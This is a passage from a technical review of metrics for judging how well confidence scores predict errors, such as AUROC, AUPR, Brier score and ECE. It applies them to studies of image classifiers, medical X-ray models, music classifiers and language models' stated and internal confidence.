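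Researchers can report both the pooled score and the score within each task. They can also score a baseline that uses each task's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer in that task. In the first example, this baseline also gets 0.81, which shows that the model's confidence adds nothing beyond identifying the task.

### Reversed scores

Entropy and distance rise as a model becomes less certain, so it is easy to enter them the wrong way round. This mistake turns an AUROC of 0.83 into 0.17. A value well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the code, although it can also mean that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

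Whether a higher score means an error is more or less likely should follow from the score's definition, and researchers should fix this direction before they see the test labels. With ten errors in 1,000 answers, choosing whichever direction gives the higher AUROC would give random scores an average of about 0.57 instead of 0.5. The sign of a coefficient in a fitted model can also be misleading. Gogulapati's combined score gave maximum softmax probability a positive weight when predicting errors, which looks reversed. He recalculated the predictions from the saved coefficients and confirmed that they were correct. The weight was positive only because the model also included entropy, which carries nearly the same information.

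Running a few artificial scores through the same code will catch many mistakes:

| Artificial confidence | AUROC | AUPR-Error (average precision) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correctness label itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 minus the label | 0 | error rate | 1 |
| Constant, equal to the accuracy | 0.5 | error rate | accuracy × error rate |
| Real confidences in random order, averaged over many shuffles | about 0.5 | slightly above the error rate | at least accuracy × error rate |

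Giving every example the same score is the best test for faults in handling ties and interpolation. AUROC is a better check on direction than average precision, which can't distinguish a constant score from one that reverses the label.

### Fitting on the test data

A function that turns scores into probabilities can't be judged fairly on the answers used to fit it, but the size of the distortion depends on the function. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so fitting it on the test answers improves its results little when the test is large. It also normally leaves AUROC unchanged.

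Binning can distort the scores much more if each bin's accuracy is computed on the same answers being scored. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 answers and its confidence is random. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence into 20 bins of 50, then replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy. The bins' accuracies differ only by chance, but the new scores rank answers higher if their bin happened to contain more right answers, so AUROC rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.6. The Brier skill score rises by only about 0.02, so the leak is much easier to miss there.

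Using the test labels to choose a threshold is another kind of leak. Song and Lee did this deliberately to see how much the best possible threshold could improve yes-or-no answers, and the scores rose by 0.9 to 27.6 percentage points. Some of that gain would remain on new data, but the experiment can't show how much.

Gogulapati avoided these leaks by dividing the data by purpose. He used 45,000 images to train the classifier and 2,000 to choose which saved version to keep. He used three more sets of 1,000 to measure typical distances, fit the combined scores and set the thresholds, respectively. He measured typical distances on a separate set because an image tends to lie closer to an average that includes it. Reusing those images to fit the combined scores would have made the distance signal look better during fitting than it was on new images.

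## What have tests on trained classifiers found?

Researchers have tested classifiers' confidence scores for about a decade, mostly on photographs. The networks in the studies from before 2025 are now obsolete, as are their accuracy figures. But several of those studies scored the same confidences with more than one metric, and different metrics often led to different conclusions.

### Harder tasks can seem easier

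In the 2016 image tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, AUROC fell from 0.97 on MNIST to 0.87 on CIFAR-100, but AUPR-Error rose from 0.48 to 0.62 because its base value rose with the error rate. Someone who looked only at AUPR-Error would conclude that softmax confidence finds errors better on CIFAR-100, the harder task. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that the areas under the curves get worse as the classifier's error rate grows, which is true of their AUROC and AUPR-Success figures but not of AUPR-Error.

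A simple model separates the effect of the ranking from that of the error rate. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. AUROC then fixes the distance between the curves, and we can calculate AUPR-Error for any error rate:

| | Error rate 1.7% | Error rate 20.7% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| AUROC 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

MNIST belongs in the top left cell and CIFAR-100 in the bottom right. The weaker ranking on CIFAR-100 alone would cut AUPR-Error from 0.62 to 0.20, but the higher error rate more than offsets this drop. This rough model overestimates AUPR-Error for both data sets, but it correctly predicts that the value rises from MNIST to CIFAR-100.

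Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments with text include three classifiers with the same AUROC, which makes the effect of the error rate easy to see:

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Success | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Reuters news into 6 subjects | 2.5% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Sorting newsgroup posts into 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Labelling the parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
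| Judging film reviews positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Of the first three datasets, the tweets have the highest AUPR-Error and the Reuters news has the highest AUPR-Success, and in each case the base value is also highest there. The film reviews and the Reuters news have nearly the same AUPR-Error, although confidence is clearly worse at separating errors from correct predictions on the film reviews.

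### Learning a confidence score

A second network might rank errors better than softmax confidence does. In 2019, Corbière and colleagues froze a classifier and trained an extra network, ConfidNet, on its internal features to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. When the classifier is wrong, this probability is always below one half, even if the classifier gave its chosen class 0.9. The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet must estimate the probability from the features.

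They compared it with maximum softmax probability and with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of the classifier with random parts switched off:

| Data set | Confidence | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Softmax | 0.971 | 0.377 | 0.9994 |
| | Dropout | 0.972 | 0.382 | 0.9994 |
| | ConfidNet | 0.978 | 0.574 | 0.9995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.9919 |
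| | Dropout | 0.921 | 0.464 | 0.9927 |
| | ConfidNet | 0.921 | 0.499 | 0.9924 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.857 | 0.720 | 0.9249 |
| | Dropout | 0.861 | 0.726 | 0.9296 |
| | ConfidNet | 0.863 | 0.737 | 0.9268 |

On MNIST, ConfidNet ranks first on all three metrics, but the size of its lead depends on the metric. The lead is negligible in AUPR-Success, small in AUROC and large in AUPR-Error. Softmax and ConfidNet can be compared directly because both confidence scores apply to the same answers.

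The difference in size arises because errors are rare. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong, and a reviewer's queue so far contains 100 errors and 100 right answers. Precision is 0.5, but those 100 right answers are only about 1% of all the right answers. Removing them from the queue would double precision at that point, while the next error's contribution to AUROC would rise by only 0.01. A reviewer working through the least confident digits would therefore notice a real improvement with ConfidNet, which AUPR-Error describes best. A user who automatically accepts most of the answers would notice much less improvement.

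On the two CIFAR sets, the best method also depended on the metric. ConfidNet had the highest AUPR-Error, but dropout had the highest AUPR-Success. A fourth method, Trust Score, compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. On a second MNIST classifier, it had a slightly higher AUPR-Error than softmax (0.359 against 0.351) but a lower AUROC (0.982 against 0.986).

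The big gain on MNIST also depended on which images Corbière and colleagues used to train ConfidNet. They normally used the classifier's own training images. When they used a held-out tenth of the data instead, AUPR-Error on MNIST fell from 0.573 to 0.334, below the 0.377 for plain softmax. They attribute the drop to how few errors an accurate classifier makes on a small held-out set. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier got about a third of the held-out images wrong, the held-out data worked very slightly better than the training images.

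### Better calibration with worse ranking

ConfidNet leaves the classifier alone, but many researchers have tried to improve confidence by changing how the classifier learns. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several training methods that other researchers had recommended for calibration. Three of them are:

- Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the labelled class, here from 1 to 0.95, and shares the rest among the other classes.
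- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion.
- Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

They trained each network three times and averaged the results. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | AURC | Errors accepted when 95% of right answers are |
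|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.932 | 0.434 | 0.9959 | 0.0049 | 33% |
| Label smoothing | 0.853 | 0.432 | 0.9838 | 0.0167 | 34% |
| Mixup | 0.912 | 0.419 | 0.9943 | 0.0062 | 31% |
| Focal loss | 0.919 | 0.431 | 0.9939 | 0.0069 | 35% |

Anyone who checked only AUPR-Error would have concluded that label smoothing was harmless. AUROC fell by 0.08, however, and AURC more than tripled.

The last column helps to identify which errors lowered AUROC. With ordinary training or with label smoothing, a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers flags about two thirds of the errors. Each flagged error ranks below at least 95% of the right answers and so gets nearly full credit in AUROC, which means the fall must come mainly from the remaining third. The figures imply that an average error in that third ranked below 79% to 90% of the right answers after ordinary training, but below only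 57% to 67% after label smoothing. These errors moved up among the confident right answers, where they have little effect on AUPR-Error.

The networks were trained separately and made different mistakes, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rerun in which a difference in accuracy can't explain the fall in AUROC. The ordinary network classified 95.91% of the test images correctly and the one with label smoothing 95.92%, but AUROC again fell with label smoothing, from 0.931 to 0.836. This time AUPR-Error also fell slightly, from 0.420 to 0.399.

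Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, they give these figures for two other networks:

| Network | Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.908 |
| | Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 |
| | Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 0.030 | 0.929 |
| | Mixup | 0.014 | 0.912 |
| | Focal loss | 0.014 | 0.923 |

Both methods improved ECE on both networks, but neither improved AUROC. The drop in AUROC varied a lot. Focal loss cut the ECE of ResNet110 by more than half while barely lowering its AUROC, so a trade-off between calibration and ranking isn't inevitable.

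### Why the two can diverge

Zhu and colleagues attribute the divergence to a difference in what calibration and error prediction require. ECE is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, so that, for example, four in five answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, whereas error prediction works best when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The training methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on every image, which can erase information about how hard each image is.

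Under ordinary training, raising the network's confidence on easy images keeps lowering the loss, even from 0.95 to 0.999. With label smoothing and a target of 0.95, raising confidence past 0.95 no longer lowers the loss, so easy images and moderately hard ones can end up with nearly the same confidence.

The 2024 paper explains this using proper scores. Its "grouping loss" measures how much the score worsens when a model gives the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. In Murphy's decomposition, this would appear as lower resolution. Zhu and colleagues found that, at a confidence of about 0.95, label smoothing improved calibration but increased the grouping loss.

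They also report that mixup and label smoothing made ECE worse on the correctly classified images, and treat this as evidence of underconfidence. This argument is weaker, because accuracy on those images is 100% by definition, so their ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. Any method that lowers confidence on them will raise it, whether or not it makes the ranking worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a positive ECE on its correct answers unless it was certain of all of them.

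Recalibration after training lowered AUROC much less. Across six combinations of network and data set, fitting a temperature on validation images lowered it by 0.002 to 0.018. Even the best temperature, chosen using the test images, raised AUROC by at most 0.0024. Recalibration was therefore almost no use for finding these networks' errors, though it did help with the unusual EfficientNet that Cattelan and Silva studied.

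### The case that calibration can help

In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) replied that the right calibration technique can help detect errors in some tasks. They found that many vision transformers are underconfident, and that methods designed to reduce overconfidence can make the underconfidence worse. An underconfident model sends too many correct answers to human reviewers.

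To fix this, Ao and colleagues adjust the temperature separately for each class, depending on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on that class. On ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling barely changed the ECE of an EfficientNet (0.145 to 0.144), while the class-by-class version lowered it to 0.014. They also report better risk-coverage curves, which is plausible because using different temperatures for different classes can change how answers rank by confidence. The argument about wasted reviews only applies if the threshold stays fixed. If a model is underconfident but ranks its answers well, its operators can lower the threshold.

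Stronger evidence that the two goals are compatible comes from the first paper by Zhu and colleagues. They looked for "flat minima", meaning network weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss. They combined two existing techniques for finding them and compared the result with correctness ranking loss (CRL), which trains a network to be more confident on images that it has classified correctly more often during training:

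| Data set and network | Training | AUROC | AUPR-Error | ECE | Multi-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Ordinary | 0.932 | 0.434 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| | CRL | 0.942 | 0.441 | 0.004 | 0.074 |
| | Flat minima | 0.954 | 0.444 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Ordinary | 0.865 | 0.656 | 0.090 | 0.351 |
| | CRL | 0.872 | 0.647 | 0.054 | 0.329 |
| | Flat minima | 0.878 | 0.635 | 0.032 | 0.306 |

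Flat minima improved AUROC, ECE and the Brier score on both data sets, so better calibration came with better ranking. But AUPR-Error got worse on CIFAR-100, and someone relying on it alone would have rejected the method. It probably got worse because the network made fewer mistakes, which lowers the base value of AUPR-Error. The error rate fell from about 24% to 22%, calculated from the difference between AURC and excess AURC, which depends only on the error rate.

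CRL on CIFAR-10 produced the opposite conflict between metrics. Confidence became better ranked and much better calibrated, but the Brier score got slightly worse. The same calculation suggests that the error rate rose from about 4.4% to 5.0%. The multi-class Brier score measures the whole classifier's performance, so the extra mistakes worsen it even if confidence predicts them well. The confidence version of the score might not have worsened.

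### New hospitals and altered images

A classifier's confidence may rank errors well on familiar data but badly on unfamiliar data. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present, making 303,768 decisions in all. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged as present were false alarms.

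Their confidence score was the distance between the network's output and its threshold for flagging the finding, which is similar to softmax confidence for yes-or-no decisions. Among flagged findings, its AUROC for separating true findings from false alarms was between 0.61 and 0.69. It was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, agreement between the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image did about as well (0.616 against 0.607).

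An AUROC in the 0.60s is modest but can still be useful. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's flagged findings reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. The researchers pooled all the findings, so the AUROC partly reflects differences between them. Within a single finding at a single site, confidence did better than chance in 14 of 20 cases for one network and 18 of 23 for the other.

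In Hanoi, the same network had an average AUROC of 0.89 for predicting the class labels, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.69 for predicting whether its flagged findings were correct. Someone who took the first figure as a measure of error prediction would badly overestimate how well a doctor could use that confidence to spot false alarms.

A good AUROC also did not guarantee a good threshold. With thresholds from the NIH data, one network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford, even though its AUROC on the Stanford X-rays was still above 0.82. A confidence threshold could fail in the same way when a model is used on data from a new source, and AUROC would not reveal it.

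Chapagai and colleagues mainly tested whether heatmaps of the image regions behind a decision could expose errors. For flagged findings, adding a heatmap measure to a confidence-based detector never raised AUROC by a meaningful amount. In Hanoi it made one network's detector worse on both metrics they used, lowering AUROC by 0.023 and raising AURC from 0.415 to 0.427. AUPR-Error would have been hard to compare across the hospitals, because its base value for this network would have been 0.64 at the NIH, 0.47 at Stanford and 0.57 in Hanoi.

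In an older study of changed conditions, Zhu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 photographs. A wide residual network's AUROC fell from 0.932 on clean images to 0.838 on corrupted ones. When the network was trained to find flat minima, its AUROC was higher on both sets but still fell, from 0.954 to 0.873.

### Does softmax confidence still compete?

Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* compared softmax confidence with more elaborate scores on CIFAR-10, using only clean images despite its title. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance alone. Adding distance to a combination of softmax confidence and entropy made the ranking worse.

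The Brier score hardly distinguished the two combinations, and ECE favoured the one with distance (0.019 against 0.026). Gogulapati also ran a practical test that helps to settle which metric was the better guide. He chose thresholds that would, with 95% statistical confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, and counted how many test images each combination could accept:

| Labelled images for choosing the threshold | Without distance | With distance |
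|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | none |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

These results agree with AUROC. A researcher who relied on ECE would have picked the combination that accepts fewer images, and that combination could not have accepted any with only 250 labelled images. The choice mattered much less at a limit of 10%, where both combinations accepted about 94% of the images with a threshold set from 1,000 labelled images. Another network or a better measure of distance might have given a different result.

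Softmax confidence also predicted errors better than two scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. When Zhu and colleagues used all three to find ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, the wide residual network's AUROC was 0.931 with softmax confidence, 0.905 with an "energy" score and 0.747 with a method called ODIN. AUPR-Error was 0.420, 0.370 and 0.221, respectively. The network's answers were the same each time, so the differences come only from the scores.

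The main challenge to softmax comes from learned confidence. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, developed the idea behind ConfidNet for music recordings. Their classifier identifies the raga, the melodic framework of a piece of Indian classical music. They object that ConfidNet's training targets can overlap. With ten classes, a target of 0.3 could belong to a right answer or a wrong one. Their version sets the target to 1 for every right answer, and for a wrong answer to

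target = p / (c + p + α)

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, c is the probability it gave to its chosen class, and α is a penalty of zero or more. This target is always below 0.5, and a larger α pushes it further down. For example, a wrong answer with c = 0.5 and p = 0.4 gets a target of 0.44 if α is 0 and 0.21 if α is 1.

Singh and colleagues evaluate with AUPR-Error and AUROC instead of ECE because they want to separate right answers from wrong ones and don't need calibrated probabilities. They report that their target consistently outperformed earlier ones, including maximum softmax probability. More separation may not always help, though. A very large α turns the task into predicting only right or wrong, and when Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet that way on CIFAR-10, its AUPR-Error fell from 0.499 to 0.480. They thought its usual finer-grained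 targets gave the network more to learn from.

In the music study, rejecting the least confident 8% of answers raised the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.98. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each raga and then averages over the ragas, so it differs from accuracy. If a classifier were 89% accurate and every rejected answer were wrong, rejecting 8% of its answers would raise its accuracy only to 89/92, or about 97%. Part of the gain to 0.98 may come from a few rare ragas, where removing a few mistakes changes the average a lot. The confidence scores were less reliable on recordings from a different collection, and Singh and colleagues had to retrain the confidence network on a labelled 5% of the new recordings to restore their reliability.

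## What have tests on language models found?

An image classifier produces a confidence score with each prediction, but researchers studying language models first had to find a way to get one. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models' judgments of their own answers helped to predict whether those answers were correct. Xiong and colleagues later reported AUROC and both versions of AUPR, and found that agreement between sampled answers worked better than the model's stated confidence. Several studies from 2026 instead report AUROC with ECE and the Brier score, which makes it easier to tell whether confidence scores rank answers poorly or are poorly calibrated.

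### Informative but badly scaled

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage confidence on each question before they tried to solve it and again after they answered. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
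| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.366 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.469 | 0.313 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Claude, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Claude, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.316 | 0.456 |

Within each row, both confidences apply to the same answers, so the error rate can't explain any difference between their scores. In every row, the same confidence scored better on both AUROC and the Brier score. This was the later confidence in every row except Claude on logic puzzles.

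The size of the change depends on the metric. GPT-5.4's AUROC on logic puzzles was only 0.011 higher after it solved them than before, well within the margin of error, but its Brier score improved by 0.156. The model was much too confident before solving the puzzles and less so afterwards, and ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286. If confidence exceeded accuracy by the same amount at every confidence level, this drop in overconfidence alone would lower the Brier score by 0.15, which is almost the whole improvement.

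The metrics also rank the two models differently on mathematics when the models give their confidence before solving the problems. Claude had the better Brier score, but its AUROC of 0.500 means its confidence was no better than chance at ranking the problems it would get right above those it would get wrong. GPT-5.4 ranked them fairly well but was far too confident. The metrics disagreed in the same way about the squeezed version of Ordering A and the constant confidence of 0.7.

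Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score of at most 0.25, whatever the accuracy is. Six of the twelve Brier scores in the table are above 0.25, so this constant confidence would have scored better in those cases. The AUROC in the same six cases is between 0.68 and 0.77, so the model's confidence was still informative, and recalibration could probably have made it useful.

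Kale limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. The models may have made more mistakes on mathematics and logic, and looked more overconfident, than they would in normal use. Neither model is still its developer's strongest, so the figures are better evidence about the metrics than about today's best models.

Kale also had 200 wrong answers sorted by type. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 0.84 before solving and 0.76 after, so a high confidence threshold would not reliably filter them out.

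Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed the same combination of good ranking and poor scale. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.04 million answers to questions in six languages. As in the method of Kadavath and colleagues, each model's confidence was the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. The last column, calculated from the average accuracy, shows what a constant confidence would score:

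| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA (facts about particular cultures) | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| MMMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.377 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

The average Brier score is worse than that of the constant forecast on all three sets, even where AUROC is above 0.8. AUROC is highest on TriviaQA, but the Brier score is best on LSQA, probably because the models' confidence was further from their accuracy on TriviaQA. The error rate can't explain the difference, because the low accuracy on TriviaQA makes the uncertainty term smaller, which should have improved its Brier score.

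Accuracy does affect the Brier score in other comparisons. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They first predicted each metric from the language, the model and the source of confidence, then added accuracy as a predictor. Accuracy explained another 10% of the variation in Brier scores and 13% in ECE, but almost none in AUROC.

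The uncertainty term can't be the whole explanation, since ECE doesn't contain one. A more likely reason is that models stay about as confident when they get more answers wrong, so their overconfidence grows as accuracy falls.

Confidence can also be worse at ranking answers when the questions require unfamiliar knowledge. When Kale translated the English questions into Marathi, an Indian language, calibration changed little. Kale then tested the models on 201 new questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. The AUROC of confidence stated after answering was only 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. Recalibration would help much less on these questions. They also differed from the translated ones in other ways, so local knowledge may not be the only cause.

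### The same answers under different prompts

A language model's confidence also depends on how researchers measure it. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had each model answer every question once, then kept its answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each.

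| Confidence score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability measured after the bare question, but a lower AUROC than token probability measured with the original prompt. Switching prompts changed which measure scored higher in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the difference exceeded the margin of error both before and after the switch. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked.

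Average ECE does not reflect this change, even though the average token probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. The scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Calibration therefore improved in some combinations and worsened in others, by an amount that depended on accuracy, and the changes cancelled out in the average.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short guess. When Kim and Kang added it to the bare question, stated confidence went from leading by 0.153 in AUROC to trailing by 0.019. A likely explanation is that a model given a bare question may put most of its probability on full-sentence answers, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects how unusual its wording is. The results on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, fit this explanation. The prompt changed the AUROC difference there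 by only 0.043 on average and never changed which measure scored higher.

Earlier papers disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability predicts errors better. Part of that disagreement may come from the prompts used to measure token probability, which some of the papers didn't report. Kim and Kang found the same effect in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

Stated confidence can also be sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang gave models a ready-made answer and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the models' confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and it was identical in 46% of pairs. On TriviaQA, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers.

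Yeom and colleagues also kept the answers fixed, but changed the language of the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" On average, this changed ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by at most 0.02, so it mainly affected the scale of the confidence scores. Individual scores could still change greatly. One correct French answer had a confidence of 1.00 when the question was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

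A small formatting change caused the sharpest conflict between metrics in their study. Qwen3-8B has a chat template (the fixed text that surrounds each message) with a setting for extended reasoning. Yeom and colleagues turned this setting on for the confidence question but read the probability of "True" immediately, before the model could write any reasoning. The 34,560 answers stayed the same:

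| Template setting | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.862 |
| Reasoning on | 0.143 | 0.270 | 0.572 |

Someone who chose between the settings by ECE would have picked the one that removed most of the information about errors from the confidence scores. The median confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.516, close to the accuracy of 0.502, so the scores were better calibrated but gave little indication of whether any particular answer was correct. The Brier score got worse because the loss of discrimination outweighed the better calibration.

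### Internal signals and repeated samples

A model's internal signals may be more reliable than its stated confidence. In multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, the probability of the chosen letter had the best calibration and discrimination of all the methods, and the percentages the model stated had the worst calibration.

The advantage of token probability disappeared on open-ended questions. Terranova and colleagues compared it with verbal hedges such as "possibly", which they converted to numbers using ratings from native speakers. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.554 and a Brier score of 0.489, and the hedges had 0.564 and 0.405. Both methods were about equally poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so the difference in Brier score came mostly from the scale of the confidence values. Both Brier scores were far worse than the score of about 0.2 that a constant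 confidence would have received.

A probe has an advantage because it learns the scale in training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence on questions about future events. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, the two confidence scores had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758) over 3,020 forecasts. But the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

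This comparison shows a problem of scale, which researchers may be able to fix without a probe. They could recalibrate the stated confidence using the same forecasts with known outcomes that they would need to train a probe.

The probe's advantage was larger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255 for stated confidence. Its lead in AUROC remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning, where the probe might have been detecting that number. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated, but after a similar check its lead in AUROC could have been due to chance.

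In one test on competition mathematics, AUROC and ECE favoured different methods. Sarfati and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. A probe had an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best confidence score that didn't use a probe, so the probe was better for choosing which solutions to check. But the model's stated confidence, after further recalibration, had an ECE of 0.125 against the probe's 0.143, so it was slightly closer to the observed accuracy.

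Reasoning also affected confidence in forecasts much less than it affected Claude's confidence on mathematics. A probe that read the forecasting model's activations before any reasoning already had an AUROC of about 0.76. For a larger version of the model, stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Trying to solve a mathematics problem may show whether the method works, whereas thinking longer about a future event adds no new facts.

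#### Errors in tool calls

Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect faulty tool calls, using 750 calls from each of 18 open models. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Perplexity, which is based on average token probability, had a mean AUROC of 0.62 on models with about eight billion parameters and 0.80 on models with 70 billion.

An AUROC above 0.80 can still leave a lot of work for reviewers. To catch 90% of the errors made by the largest models, the probes also had to flag about 34% of the correct calls. About 11% of those models' calls were wrong. A reviewer who checked every flagged call would therefore read about 40% of all calls, and about a quarter of the calls they read would be errors.

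Yeats and colleagues compared the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Hermes-3, which other developers had trained for tool use from the same base model. The probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3. The researchers took this as a sign that probes work better on general-purpose models, but AUPR could easily give a different result here.

However, the two models made very different errors. Llama got 53% of its calls right, and 37% of its calls used the wrong type of data, such as text where a number belonged. Hermes-3 got 84% right and made this mistake in 5% of its calls. Type errors may be easier to detect than other errors.

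Normalised AUPR, which divides AUPR-Error by the error rate, would probably reverse the result. Llama's error rate was 47%, so a perfect detector would score only 2.1. A detector for Hermes-3 would exceed that score with an AUPR-Error of 0.35. Neither metric can show which model's activations are more informative when the models' errors differ so much.

These were single calls, each graded separately. An agent on a long task may make hundreds of calls, and one early mistake can cause many later ones. Neither Yeats and colleagues nor Kale tested confidence on such tasks, so their results don't show how well confidence would predict an agent's eventual failure. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders, so Kale had to use stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

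#### Combining two signals

Researchers can also improve confidence by asking the same question more than once. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The confidence scores applied to the most common answer among the samples. The average AUROCs were:

| Confidence score | Mathematics | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
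| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Average of the two, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

Averaging the two signals over two samples worked better than using either one with eight samples. This must be partly because two samples either agree or disagree, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. Comparing results from two and eight samples is less controlled than comparing signals using two samples, because the most common answer can change as samples are added. The result also concerns only ranking, and an average of two signals isn't necessarily a good estimate of the probability of being right.

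### Training models to have better confidence

Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally improved the discrimination of token probabilities and sampled agreement but worsened their calibration. It improved the calibration of stated confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* takes a more direct approach by rewarding the model for a good Brier score as well as for right answers. In principle this reward favours both calibration and discrimination, but a better Brier score after such training doesn't prove that discrimination improved, because better calibration alone can lower the score a lot. Suppose a model is right half of the time and always states 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.5. If it learns to state 50% every time, the score falls to 0.25, although its AUROC is still 0.5. To score below 0.25, it would have to distinguish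 right answers from wrong ones.

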